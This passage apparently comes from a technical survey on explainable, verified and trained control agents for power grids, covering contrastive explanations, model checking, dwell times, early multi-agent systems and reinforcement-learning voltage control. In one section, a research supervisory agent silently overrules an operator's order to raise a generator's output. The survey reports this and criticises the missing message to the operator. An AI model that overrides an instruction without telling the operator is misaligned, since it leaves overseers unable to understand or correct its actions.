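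The prototype doesn't answer "why not that?", and its log contains only the guards that held. An answer to "why not connect the capacitor?" also needs the guard that failed, so the invented trace includes an entry for it. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives a method for answering "why did you do X instead of F?". The method arranges the agent's goals and plans in a tree and finds where the paths to X and F separate. The answer leaves out anything above that point because it applies to both options. In the grid case, the answer leaves out the goal of restoring voltage and says that the capacitor was not available and the station had reserve. If both plans had been possible and the agent had been free to choose between them, the answer would have included a preference.

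Contrastive answers are much shorter than full ones, which helps an operator with 15 seconds to read. In one of Winikoff's examples, an agent fetching coffee needs six facts to explain why it picked up its own staff card, but only two to explain why it didn't take a colleague's. Across 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical contrastive answer stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten facts.

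Winikoff also tested the explanations on 104 people recruited online, who judged a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. People who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who saw full ones, with median scores on a five-point scale of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation at all. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read nothing. People preferred the full explanation when the software picked an alternative for comparison that they had probably not considered. The participants were not operators and only judged the systems, so the results are weak evidence about control rooms. They do suggest that a full explanation can be worse than a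 partial one, and that the operator should be able to name the alternative.

Operators may also ask why the agent is doing nothing. Dennis and Oren (2021) define a small agent language in which doing nothing is a plan, so the agent can explicitly choose it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) adds a separate program, the Explainer, which answers an operator's questions from stored sensor data, beliefs and plans. It can explain past actions from these records alone. To explain why the agent will not do something in the future, it has to run the agent's reasoning cycle and test whether the goal is feasible.

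### What verification proves

Explicit beliefs and plans also let engineers check the agent's choices before they switch it on. In model checking, a program works through every possible run of a system and tests whether a stated property always holds. Johansson notes that no algorithm can settle every such question for a system that mixes continuous physics with discrete decisions. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues therefore check only the agent in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018). They prove that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe, which is a weaker claim than that nothing bad will ever happen.

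For the grid agent, one such property would be

□ (A raise_setpoint → B station_has_reserve)

The square means "at every moment", A marks an action by the agent and B a belief. The formula therefore means that whenever the agent raises the setpoint, it believes that the station has reserve. The model checker tests this with every combination of beliefs that could arrive from outside, including implausible ones. The property holds for the plans above. If the setpoint plan had to connect a line before raising the setpoint, the reserve could disappear between the two steps, and the model checker would find a run in which this happened.

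This kind of search found mistakes in the satellite code, which its programmers had already tested in simulation and on hardware. For example, the agent had no plan for what to do if it learned, after abandoning its manoeuvre, that another thruster had broken. Tests had missed this because it happens only when information changes unusually fast. The method can miss similar mistakes, because Dennis and colleagues assume that reasoning takes no time and let new information arrive only when the agent acts.

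The search can also take a long time. Checking that a satellite reaches its place in a formation required 33 states and 10 seconds on a laptop when nothing could break. A similar check required 16,609 states and almost 79 minutes when any of three thrusters could fail. Ten independent yes-or-no beliefs have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. An agent for a whole grid would have far more than twenty, so engineers would have to verify it in parts or limit the facts used in each decision.

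Even a complete proof about the agent cannot establish that the station really has 120 megavars left, or that a setpoint of 408 kilovolts will bring the substation back above 390. Those claims need accurate measurements and a model of the grid. In the group's cruise-control example, other researchers had already proved, from the equations of motion, how far a car must stay behind the one in front to avoid a collision. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent accelerates only when it believes that the distance is safe. Together the two proofs rule out a collision, provided that the car measures and calculates the distance correctly. Separating the proofs makes this condition explicit, so an engineer can question it.

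### Two stable controllers, one unstable system

The grid may become unstable when an agent switches between two controllers, even if engineers have tested each one separately and found it stable.

Johansson gives an example with two quantities, x₁ and x₂, that should both return to zero. They could be two deviations from a target. Their rates of change under each controller are:

| | Rate of change of x₁ | Rate of change of x₂ |
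|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | −x₁ + 10x₂ | −100x₁ − x₂ |
| Controller 2 | −x₁ + 100x₂ | −10x₁ − x₂ |

If x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates of a point, either controller on its own makes the point spiral in towards zero. The spiral is stretched, so the point alternates between moving away from zero for a quarter turn and coming closer for a quarter turn, and it ends each full turn slightly nearer than it started. Controller 1 brings the point closer when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and controller 2 does so when their signs differ. A supervisor that always picks the controller that brings the point closer makes it reach zero quickly. If it always picks the other controller, the point keeps moving away from zero. Solving the equations shows that its distance from zero then roughly triples every quarter turn, or about every 0.05 seconds if time is in seconds.

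One remedy is to wait long enough between switches for each controller to do its work. The necessary wait follows from Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function V assigns to every state of the system a number, rather like an amount of energy, that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V keeps falling under a controller, the system approaches the target. Suppose each controller has its own Lyapunov function, and let

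- λ (lambda) be the rate at which the active controller's function is certain to fall, so that after τ seconds it is at most e^(−λτ) times its starting value;
- μ (mu) be the largest factor by which one controller's function can exceed another's in the same state;
- τ (tau) be the dwell time, the time the agent waits between one switch and the next.

While a controller is active, its function shrinks by at least the factor e^(−λτ). At the switch the next controller's function takes over, and its value can be up to μ times higher. From the start of one controller's turn to the start of the next, the value therefore changes by at most μe^(−λτ). It is sure to fall if this factor is less than 1, which means

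τ > ln μ / λ

For μ = 4 and λ = 0.2 per second, stability is guaranteed if the agent waits longer than (ln 4)/0.2, or about 6.9 seconds, between switches. If it waits 10 seconds, the factor is 4 × e^(−2), or about 0.54, so the value falls by nearly half or more with every switch. If it waits only 5 seconds, the factor is about 1.47 and stability is no longer guaranteed. The system may still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If one Lyapunov function works for all the controllers, μ is 1 and ln μ is 0, so there is no limit on how often the agent may switch.

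A fixed wait could hinder the agent in an emergency such as the Swedish transformer fault, when automatic controllers switched 35 devices in seven seconds. Hespanha and Morse proved in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* that switching among stable linear systems is safe as long as it is slow on average. As stated in *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023), the rule limits the number of switches in any period to a fixed allowance N₀ plus the period's length divided by the average dwell time. With an allowance of 2 and an average dwell time of 7 seconds, the agent could switch up to ten times in a minute, with some switches in quick succession.

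The calculated wait depends on the Lyapunov functions that engineers choose, and a poor choice makes it longer than necessary. Researchers are still studying how to find good ones. *Minimum Average Dwell-Time Computations via Continuous Piecewise Quadratic Lyapunov Functions* (Andersen and Hafstein, 2026) uses linear programming to search for them and compares the efficiency of two families of functions. The method covers linear systems, but a grid behaves linearly only near one operating condition. The condition above also assumes that all the controllers steer towards the same target, so it applies to an agent that changes gains. An agent that changes setpoints also moves the target, and engineers have to analyse that separately.

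If the analysis of the physics gives a dwell time of 6.9 seconds, the programmer can add the guard "at least 7 seconds since the last switch" to every plan that changes a controller. Model checking can then prove that the agent never switches without believing that this time has passed, as it did for the safe distance between cars. An operator who asks why the agent has not yet changed the gains can see in the trace that only three seconds have passed since the last switch.

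The thresholds in the abstraction layer matter for the same reason. In the invented case, "voltage low" appears when the voltage falls below 390 kilovolts and disappears only when it rises above 392. Johansson's thermostat has a similar gap, turning the radiator on at 18 degrees and off at 20. The satellite code uses the same pressure threshold, 1, in both directions, so a reading that hovered around 1 could make a thruster count as broken, then working, then broken again within moments.

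### False beliefs and missing plans

Suppose the maintenance crew finished at noon and the capacitor is ready, but nobody updated its status. The agent still rules out the capacitor plan. If an operator asks "why not connect the capacitor?", the agent's answer describes its reasoning accurately but is wrong about the substation. An operator who took the crew's call will notice the error at once. A stuck voltage sensor is more dangerous. If it reads 388 kilovolts while the true value is 415, the agent raises a voltage that is already close to the upper limit of 420. The agent's reason is still easy to read, and every property the model checker proved still holds.

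Readable beliefs help people find out what kind of mistake occurred. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) compare a car that speeds because it has stored the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it believes speeding is the best way to avoid an accident. The first car needs better data, while the second car's rules may need review. But the trace must also record where each belief came from. In Koeman and colleagues' method, the chain of reasons ends at "perceived", without showing which instrument supplied the reading or when. The satellite design included a log of the raw data, but the prototype kept only the latest reading. A grid agent's entry for "voltage low" should include the value, the sensor and the time, so that an operator can compare the reading with one from a neighbouring substation.

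The other weakness is that people have to write the rules. Someone chose 390 kilovolts as the threshold and put the capacitor ahead of the setpoint. The trace can show that the agent followed this order, but it can't show the reason for the order unless the engineer wrote it down. Missing plans are harder to notice. The invented agent has no plan for high voltage, so during a rise like the one in Spain it would do nothing, and it could truthfully report that none of its plans applied.

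Engineers who write plans for a rational agent have to foresee the situations, agree on the remedies, and revise both whenever a new line or power station changes which remedy works. A trained agent doesn't need hand-written plans, but that also means it has no plan to cite when explaining a decision to an operator.

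## What did the first supervisory agents for power networks do?

Engineers built the first agents for power networks by hand, from diagnosis rules, stability calculations and optimisation programs. Between the early 1990s and about 2010, they proposed agents with very different amounts of authority. Some would only advise, while others would reduce a generator's output or disconnect customers before operators reacted. Only one of these systems clearly went into regular service, and it gave advice without controlling any equipment.

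### Advice after a fault

When a short circuit hits a transmission network, relays open circuit breakers and hundreds of alarms reach the control room. In 1988, the Spanish electricity company Iberdrola decided to build software to help its operators make sense of these alarms. By early 1994, its northern control room in Bilbao was running seven cooperating agents on five computers. The software that linked them came from ARCHON, a European research project whose aim, according to the European Union's research database CORDIS, was to develop multi-agent systems for supervising power-system control. *Using Archon to develop real-world DAI applications* confirms that the agents ran online at Iberdrola and that a second set ran at the particle physics laboratory CERN.

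The agents observed alarms and periodic snapshots of the network. Some alarms gave the exact time a breaker or relay had operated. Others gave the time the control system had collected them, which could be off by five seconds. A relay can open a breaker, reclose it and open it again in less time than that, so these alarms often cannot show the order of events. But the exact alarms had low priority on Iberdrola's data links and could arrive late in a large disturbance, when operators most needed them.

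Iberdrola therefore kept an older diagnosis program that used the rough alarms and added a new one for the exact alarms. After a fault, one agent first checked whether the alarms came from planned maintenance or from a fault it already knew about. If not, both diagnosis agents listed suspect equipment. Another agent identified the part of the network that had lost power at the start. The faulty element had to be inside that area, so this shortened the older program's list. A restoration agent then planned how to bring the network back into service, and planned again if the diagnosis changed in the meantime.

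Operators first saw a tentative list of suspected faults, which they could work with while a slower analysis produced a checked list. They could change the restoration plan, run it in a simulation to check its effects for themselves, or ask for a new plan that met a condition they set. They could also look through a log of earlier disturbances. ARCHON's developers reported that the combined system gave better and sometimes faster results than the separate programs, and that it still produced an answer when one agent failed, but they published no figures for these benefits.

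ARCHON's agents served a single control room. In *Agent Concept for Intelligent Distributed Coordination in the Electric Power Grid* (2001), Smathers and Goldsmith of Sandia, an American national laboratory, proposed agents that would mediate between control rooms. These agents would coordinate messages between control areas, the parts of the grid that individual companies keep in balance, and security coordinators, which watch over several such areas. The system was an untested concept. Two years later, the missed alarms and disbelieved phone calls of the Ohio blackout showed that coordination between control rooms was a real problem.

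### Regions that swing against each other

Other researchers wanted agents to act on the grid themselves, and oscillations were an obvious target because they can grow within seconds. A generator on a grid behaves a little like a weight on a spring. If it gets ahead of the others, electrical forces pull it back, and it overshoots. In a local oscillation, one power station swings against its neighbours about once a second. In an inter-area oscillation, the generators in one region swing together against those in another, and power flows back and forth over the long lines between them. Inter-area oscillations are slower, often about one every three seconds (0.3 Hz), because more mass is moving and the long lines act as weak springs.

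The swings normally die away, but if they grow, relays start to disconnect lines and generators. *Sparsity-Promoting Optimal Wide-Area Control of Power Networks* links an unstable inter-area oscillation to the blackout of 10 August 1996, which cut off 7.5 million customers in western North America. Even without a blackout, such oscillations limit how much power a grid can carry between regions (Gupta, 2021).

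Most power-system stabilisers rely on measurements at their own generator, which can mix local swings with the inter-area swing between regions. Suppose the west of a grid is momentarily running 10 millihertz (thousandths of a hertz) fast and the east 10 millihertz slow, while two western power stations are also swinging against each other by 15 millihertz either way. One station measures 10 + 15 = 25 millihertz fast. The other measures 10 − 15 = −5 millihertz, so it appears slow although its region is running fast. Filters can partly separate the local and inter-area swings because they have different frequencies. Subtracting the average of the eastern stations from the average of the western ones gives a much clearer signal. The local swing cancels out, leaving only the inter-area swing of 20 millihertz.

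*Power system stability agents using robust wide area control* (Ni, Heydt and Mili, 2002) describes a supervisory stabiliser that uses such measurements from across the grid. The local stabilisers stay in place, and the supervisor adds damping that they could not achieve with local signals. Two controllers acting on the same generators can work against each other, so Ni and colleagues used principles from multi-agent systems to coordinate them. They designed the supervisor to be robust, so that it should still work when the grid's behaviour differs from the model or an unforeseen disturbance occurs.

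They tested the supervisor on a simulated grid with 29 generators and 179 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads connect. Zhang's thesis on damping inter-area oscillations with wide-area measurements describes a model of exactly this size as a simplified version of the western North American grid, which broke apart in 1996. The two models are probably the same.

Remote signals take time to arrive, and *Damping of Electromechanical Oscillations in Power Systems using Wide Area Control* warns that a long delay may harm stability. A short calculation shows how. Damping works by pushing against the movement. If the push arrives d seconds late in an oscillation of frequency f, and nothing corrects for the delay, the share of the damping that remains is

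cos(360° × f × d)

For an oscillation at 0.3 Hz, a delay of 0.2 seconds leaves 93% of the damping and a delay of 0.5 seconds leaves 59%. At 0.83 seconds, a quarter of the oscillation's period, the damping falls to zero, and beyond that the supervisor amplifies the oscillation. For a local oscillation at 1 Hz, the damping reaches zero at only 0.25 seconds, which is a good reason to leave local oscillations to local stabilisers.

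Ni and colleagues' supervisor is close to an ordinary feedback controller that uses measurements from a wider area, although they call their stabilisers agents. Its output changes continuously during every swing, so an operator could not follow a reason for each change. Information that changes more slowly would be more useful, such as which regions are swinging, how quickly the swings are dying away and whether the remote measurements are still arriving.

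*Strategic power infrastructure defense (SPID)* (Liu, 2004) describes a multi-agent system that was more ambitious than the supervisory stabiliser. It came from a consortium of four universities, including Arizona State and Virginia Tech. Its agents were meant to assess how vulnerable the grid was, watch for hidden failures in protective devices and act to stop cascades.

### An agent that overrules an order

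In *Multi-Agent based Dynamic Stability Control for Low-Frequency Global Mode of Oscillations* (Hiyama and Zhang, 2008), the supervisory agent monitors how well the grid damps its slowest oscillation. If the damping becomes too weak, the agent reduces a generator's output, a decision that an operator would recognise.

Monitoring agents send measurements over a computer network every half second. The supervisor fits a simple mathematical model of the grid to the power flow on a main line and the changes in voltage angle at its far end, then calculates the model's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue describes how one oscillation develops. Its real part, α, determines how fast the swings shrink (if α is negative) or grow (if α is positive), because their size after t seconds is proportional to e^(αt).

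The fitted model moves in steps of T = 0.5 seconds, so it first yields a number z whose size |z| is the factor by which the oscillation shrinks in one step. The supervisor converts this with

α = ln|z| / T

If |z| is 0.928, for example, α is about −0.15. An oscillation at 0.3 Hz takes 3.3 seconds per swing, so each swing is about 61% as large as the one before (e^(−0.15 × 3.3) ≈ 0.61). Half-second samples can capture only oscillations below 1 Hz, which is enough for a supervisor that looks for slow ones. The whole calculation takes less than half a second.

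Engineers set a limit for α in advance. When α rises above it, the supervisor picks the generator whose speed is fluctuating most, according to an index it updates every 60 seconds. A control agent at that generator then lowers its power setpoint.

Hiyama and Zhang tested the system on an analogue simulator at the research laboratory of Kyushu Electric, a Japanese power company. Four thermal generators fed a much larger grid over a long line. In each run, unit 1 received an order to raise its output steadily. When damping fell below the limit, the supervisor blocked any further increase and reduced the output slightly. The table shows three of the four runs, with output as a fraction of a reference value.

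| Stabilisers in service | Limit for α | Size of each swing relative to the last | Output unit 1 reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional on unit 4 | −0.25 | 43% | 0.4 |
| Conventional on units 1 and 4 | −0.4 | 26% | 0.5 |
| Fuzzy-logic on unit 1, conventional on unit 4 | −0.4 | 26% | 0.6 |

The last two runs have the same limit, so the extra output in the third comes from the better local stabiliser on unit 1. The supervisor only finds the point where the generator has to stop.

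Hiyama and Zhang conclude that the scheme could work on large grids, but a test with four generators is too small to support that conclusion. The large neighbouring grid in the simulation also easily made up for any lost output. On a real grid, another power station would have to replace that output, perhaps over a line that is already full.

In these runs the supervisor overrules an order. An operator who has asked for 0.6 sees the generator stop at 0.5 and then fall back a little, as it might with a stuck valve. Hiyama and Zhang describe no message to the operator, although the supervisor already has all the information needed for one. It could report that it stopped the increase because swings at 0.3 Hz were dying away too slowly, and show the measured α next to the limit. It could add that it chose unit 1 because that unit was fluctuating most. The operator might then reasonably object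 that the unit that fluctuates most is not always the best one to turn down.

### An agent at every bus

A cascade can leave a little time between the first overload and the relays' response. In the western American blackout of 1996, lines were overloaded for 22 seconds before relays began to disconnect equipment in quick succession (Hines and Talukdar, 2007, *Controlling cascading failures with cooperative autonomous agents*). Disconnecting some customers in time can limit the damage. On 2 July 1996, a cascade cut off two million customers. The same disturbance occurred the next day, but operators disconnected most of Boise, Idaho, and the event stayed far smaller.

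Hines and Talukdar wanted software to make such decisions in the seconds available. They thought it impossible to control a large grid from one place in real time, since the eastern North American grid alone had about 50,000 buses. They therefore put an agent at every bus and let it control only the equipment there.

The agents use model predictive control. Each agent measures the state of the network, divides the next stretch of time into intervals and plans its actions for all of them. The plan must remove every violation by the end of the last interval at the lowest total cost to society. The agent carries out only the first step, then measures and plans again. It uses a detailed model of its surroundings and a rough one of distant parts of the grid, and it assumes that the other agents will also choose well.

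That last assumption can be wrong. Suppose a line is overloaded by 60 MW and either of two agents could relieve it by disconnecting customers. If each expects the other to do nothing, they disconnect 120 MW between them. If each expects the other to act, the line stays overloaded and a relay switches it off. If they exchange plans, they can disconnect 30 MW each. In Hines and Talukdar's simulations on standard test networks, including one with 118 buses, the agents met their goals with limited communication, and cooperation greatly improved the results.

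Two agents could each report to an operator that they "disconnected 60 MW to relieve an overloaded line", and both reasons would sound correct even if together the agents had cut off twice as many customers as necessary. A useful explanation would also include what each agent expected the other to do. With thousands of agents, something would have to combine these explanations before they reached the control room.

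### Controllers in British substations

The British project AuRA-NMS (autonomous regional active network management system) came closer to field use. It dealt with distribution networks, the lower-voltage networks that deliver power to customers. According to UKRI's *AURA-NMS*, the research funder's account, the project explored how to move authority gradually from the central control room to substation controllers that cooperate as equals. These controllers could open and close switches to restore supply after a fault and use small local generators to help hold voltage. Green (2009), in *AuRA-NMS*, adds that they could control tap-changers, which alter a transformer's output voltage, and the limits placed on generators.

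Several algorithms had to share this equipment. *Exploiting intelligent systems techniques within an autonomous regional active network management system*, by Davidson, McArthur and colleagues, lists restoration, voltage control, power-flow management and optimisation of the network's performance. These can conflict. On a windy night, for example, a wind farm may raise the local voltage and overload a line at the same time. The voltage algorithm could correct the voltage with a tap-changer, but only reducing the wind farm's output would also relieve the line. An agent-based layer combined the algorithms' proposals. If it recorded which algorithm proposed each action, an operator could find out why the wind farm had to reduce its output.

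By the end of the project in June 2010, the algorithms were running on a computer suitable for substations, and the team had tested them against real-time simulations of several networks. The team had also prepared a controller for open-loop testing in a real substation that autumn, in which it would calculate actions that nobody would carry out. EPRI's *AuRA-NMS Autonomous Regional Active Network Management System Project* classifies the work as laboratory testing and simulation.

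Simpler forms of active network management, in which software adjusts generators' output to keep a network within its limits, did reach customers. SP Energy Networks' *Innovative network management supports renewables and economic growth* (2021) reports that a trial at Dunbar in Scotland connected more renewable generation than would otherwise have been possible. The company had been a partner in AuRA-NMS. The trial shows that network companies wanted the function, but not whether they wanted cooperating agents to provide it.

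McArthur, who worked on AuRA-NMS, also worked on *Current-Based Trip Coil Analysis of Circuit Breakers for Fault Diagnosis* (Hosseini, Stephen and colleagues, 2018), which diagnoses faults in a breaker from the current in the coil that releases it. This kind of diagnosis is closer to ARCHON than to AuRA-NMS, because people still decide what to do about the fault. McArthur later returned to the question of trust with Cassidy, Brown and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Autonomous Models for Power Systems*, a retrospective case study.

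### Why so few went into service

The designers mostly give technical reasons. A supervisory stabiliser needs fast, precisely timed measurements from distant places. In 2021 Gupta still described the spread of suitable instruments as recent, so in 2002 Ni and colleagues were designing for equipment that many grids did not yet have.

Agents that share a decision have trouble agreeing on it. Hines and Talukdar tried an earlier method for distributed agents to find the best solution together, but it was unreliable and converged very slowly, if at all. Cooperation also gives each agent more information to process, and in a badly designed system the load can grow without limit. In 2007 they knew of no protection scheme for a whole network that relied only on distributed autonomous agents. Wang and Govindarasu, in *Multi-Agent based Attack-Resilient System Integrity Protection for Smart Grid*,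 later observed that most of the schemes in use were still centralised, even though centralisation gives cyberattackers a single target.

Existing equipment was another obstacle. UKRI notes that engineers had designed distribution networks for simple operation without active control, and that much of the equipment was too expensive to replace before the end of its long life. Network companies also differed. *AuRA-NMS* (2010), an account of the system built for EDF Energy and SP Energy Networks, describes different requirements and approaches to deployment at the two companies.

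ARCHON avoided much of this. Iberdrola's control system was another company's proprietary product, and Iberdrola considered it too risky to build new functions into it. The agents therefore ran alongside it and reused a diagnosis program that already worked. But the developers found that their hand-written knowledge fit some parts of the network better than others. The agents used nearly the same rules for relays at 400 and 132 kilovolts, although the 400-kilovolt relays were more reliable. Relays in the north-west also differed from those elsewhere, because the network had grown out of several companies. The developers planned smaller agents that would each hold detailed knowledge of one part of the network.

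All these explanations come from people who wanted the agents to succeed. A network company might have said simply that the evidence was thin. Wrong advice from ARCHON would have wasted some of an operator's time, whereas a wrong action by one of Hines and Talukdar's agents could have left a town without power, and the evidence for trusting those agents came from simulations.

### One imbalance, three reasons

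People designed these agents piece by piece, so each piece had a purpose that someone could state. Saleem and Lind (2009), in *Reasoning about Control Situations in Power Systems*, turned this into a method by describing a network in terms of goals and the means of achieving them, so that each agent can relate its measurements to its purpose. Their example is a small network with three generators and four groups of customers that has lost its connection to the main grid and is short of power.

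| Agent | Its goal | How it interprets the shortage | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Balance the whole network | Supply and demand do not match | Sends new setpoints to the generators |
| Generator | Deliver power and earn money | Frequency is falling, and the network wants more power | Supplies more power |
| Load | Get the power it needs at a stable voltage | Voltage has dropped, and power is short | Looks for an agent that can help, or asks for more power |

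All three interpretations are correct, and the model records how they relate. An operator who asks why a generator has raised its output could therefore receive the generator's reason or the regulator's. The regulator's reason is usually better in a control room because it concerns the whole network.

Saleem and Lind also distinguish three goals an agent may have after a fault. It can find the failed component and replace it or switch to a spare. If that is impossible, it can leave the component in service and compensate for the disturbance. If that is too risky, it can shut part of the system down to protect the rest, possibly before anyone knows the cause. Each goal requires something different from the operator. A crew may have to repair the failed component, and compensation may use up reserves that somebody has to monitor. After a protective shutdown, the agent may be unable to explain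 what went wrong, and the operator then has to find the cause before reconnecting anything.

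## How do agents trained by trial and error choose actions that stabilise the grid?

Engineers decide what the agent can observe, what it may do and how to score the results. The agent then makes thousands of attempts in a simulator, and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy to favour the actions that scored well. This method, reinforcement learning, has produced agents that choose an action within milliseconds, but researchers have sometimes had to study an agent's behaviour after training to find out what it had learned.

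### Learning to hold voltage

Grid Mind, an agent built in California with funding from the State Grid Corporation of China, learned a task much like the low-voltage case above. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on a standard test grid with 14 buses and five generators. The agent had to bring the voltage at every bus to between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit, meaning 95% to 105% of its nominal value.

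The state is what the agent observes, here the voltages at the buses and the power flows on the lines. An action is a new set of voltage setpoints for the five generators. After each action, a power-flow simulator calculates where the voltages would settle, and the agent receives a numerical reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (Thayer and Overbye, 2020), the reward is 100 if every bus voltage is in range, −50 if any is out of range, and −100 if any is extreme. An episode is an attempt at one grid condition, and its final score is the average reward over the actions taken.

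In the eighth episode, the agent needed two actions. With these values, the first would earn −50 because some buses were still out of range, and the second would earn 100. The average would be 25. By episode 5,000, the agent corrected six buses with a single action, which would earn 100.

The algorithm behind this improvement keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each state. After every action it updates the estimate:

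new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the new state − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the old estimate is 20. The action leaves one bus out of range, which gives a reward of −50, but the best action in the new state has an estimate of 100. The new estimate is 20 + 0.1 × (−50 + 0.9 × 100 − 20) = 22, and with repetition it approaches 40. The estimate for an action that fixes everything at once approaches 100, so the agent comes to prefer that action.

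Grid Mind uses a neural network that takes in the measurements and produces an estimate for every action, because a table of estimates would need a row for every possible combination of voltages. Its policy is to pick the action with the highest estimate. Early in training it mostly acts at random, because it cannot learn about actions it never tries. In the version that Shi and Wang (2019) presented to American regulators in *Grid Mind*, the probability of a random action starts at 100% and falls by a twentieth of its current value each episode, so it is about 8% after 50 episodes. Other algorithms train a network that gives each action a probability directly.

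Because Grid Mind changes only the setpoints of voltage regulators, it supervises feedback controllers and does not replace them.

### A reward for disconnecting customers

The reward becomes harder to write when every option does some harm. In an emergency an agent may have to disconnect customers, which engineers call load shedding, to stop a voltage collapse. A simple reward for this task is

reward = −(w × D + L)

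D is the voltage shortfall, measured as percentage points below 95% of nominal multiplied by the seconds it lasts. L is the load disconnected, in megawatts. The weight w is the number of megawatts the designer would give up to avoid one unit of shortfall. Only the balance between the two penalties matters, so one weight is enough. In this invented case, the agent has three options:

| Action | Shortfall D | Load lost L | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 2 | Reward if w = 4 |
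|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect nobody | 8 points for 10 s = 80 | 0 | −40 | −160 | −320 |
| Disconnect 50 MW | 6 points for 5 s = 30 | 50 | −65 | −110 | −170 |
| Disconnect 120 MW | 5 points for 1 s = 5 | 120 | −122.5 | −130 | −140 |

With a weight of 0.5 the agent learns to wait, with 2 it learns to disconnect 50 MW, and with 4 it learns to disconnect 120 MW, about the load of a small town. Its choice changes at weights of 1 and 2.8. The grid is the same in every column, so these differences come entirely from the weight, which an engineer chose before training.

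Designers can also set a deadline for voltage recovery. If the reward subtracts a further 1,000 whenever voltage is still low after 10 seconds, disconnecting nobody scores −1,040 even at the lowest weight, and the agent disconnects 50 MW instead. Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021) similarly build time-dependent requirements for voltage recovery into both the state and the reward in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

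The same trade-off appears in routine control. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control in Partially Observable Distribution* (2024), a large penalty on voltage violations makes them rarer but increases network energy losses, while a small penalty leaves some violations in place.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, used the reward to reduce wear. Their agents controlled 17 tap-changing transformers on a simulated 200-bus grid and earned a bonus for each one they left alone. In the published counts for 10,000 test cases, one agent moved an average of 16.2 transformers without the bonus and 10.6 with a bonus of 2. Another agent trained with the same bonus still moved 14.4, so the reward influenced the agents' behaviour but did not determine it.

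### How well voltage agents do

Shi and Wang reported that Grid Mind performed very well under all their test conditions. Thayer and Overbye rebuilt the experiment and trained an agent that could choose one of five settings for each of five generators, giving 3,125 possible actions. With every line in service, the agent corrected the voltages in all 5,000 test episodes using only two of those actions.

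The task was easier than it looked because three generators in the test grid start with setpoints above 1.05, so every episode begins with high voltage, and the load changes in the tests never made voltage too low. Two fixed sets of setpoints were enough to solve it. When a line was also out of service, the success rate fell to 83.8%. If the first action failed, the agent sometimes repeated it or cycled through the same few actions until the episode ended.

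Thayer and Overbye then made the task harder by using much larger changes in load and generation, and they stopped agents from repeating an action within an episode. For comparison, they also wrote a simple rule that finds the bus with the worst voltage and changes the setpoint of the nearest generator. On the 14-bus grid, the rule succeeded in 40.8% of the episodes that began with a violation, the best type of trained agent in 36.2% and random actions in 16.5%. Many of the remaining episodes may have had no solution. On grids with 200 and 500 buses, where the agents could also switch capacitors, no trained agent beat the rule either. Operators would also need no separate explanation of the rule's actions, because each one adjusts the generator nearest to the worst voltage.

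Simple rules still compete with trained agents in some newer work. *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026) compares a trained agent with droop control, in which each charging site responds to its own voltage according to a fixed curve. Under mild load and with no limits set by the cars' batteries, both cut the hours of low average voltage from 13 to 6. Under heavy load, neither reduced those hours.

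The most encouraging test on a large grid model comes from Shi and colleagues, who worked with ISO New England, the region's transmission system operator. They simplified its model from about 21,000 buses to about 1,200 and trained an agent on 20 selected outages of one or two elements. They then tested it on ten outages not used in training, in 5,000 simulated cases, and it corrected the voltages in one step every time. This is good evidence that a trained agent can cope with changes in the network. The evidence that the agent is needed is weaker, because the study compares learning algorithms only with each other and a simple rule might have solved the same cases.

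A trained agent can also work much closer to the fast controllers. PSERC, a consortium of American universities, simulated an agent that sends commands to generators' excitation systems, which contain the voltage regulators. Voltage recovered quickly on grids of 9 and 2,000 buses, but would have declined slowly under conventional control alone.

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports a field trial of a prototype in the control centre of State Grid's company in Jiangsu, China. Its agents regulate voltage and reduce losses without overloading lines, and they retrain periodically while in service. Because retraining can change an agent's decisions, the software version in its records is especially important.

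### Emergency control

Emergency agents often act on equipment directly. Thayer and Overbye describe two agents trained by Huang and colleagues (2020). One switches on a braking resistor, which absorbs power so that generators don't speed up and fall out of step. The other disconnects as little load as possible while keeping the recovering voltage above a required curve. Both worked in simulation, on grids of only 10 and 14 buses. Zhang and colleagues' load-shedding agent, also tested in simulation, acted faster and more effectively than a conventional low-voltage relay.

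Frequency agents can change the output of power stations instead of disconnecting customers, in which case they are again supervising other controllers. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests several agents on operating data from the East China Grid. The agents decided in under 20 milliseconds. Three of them corrected frequency in every test case, but left lines overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 cases. An operator who saw only the message "frequency restored" would have missed these overloads, so a report on an emergency action should also cover the limits that the agent failed to meet or was not trying to meet.

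### Switching substations

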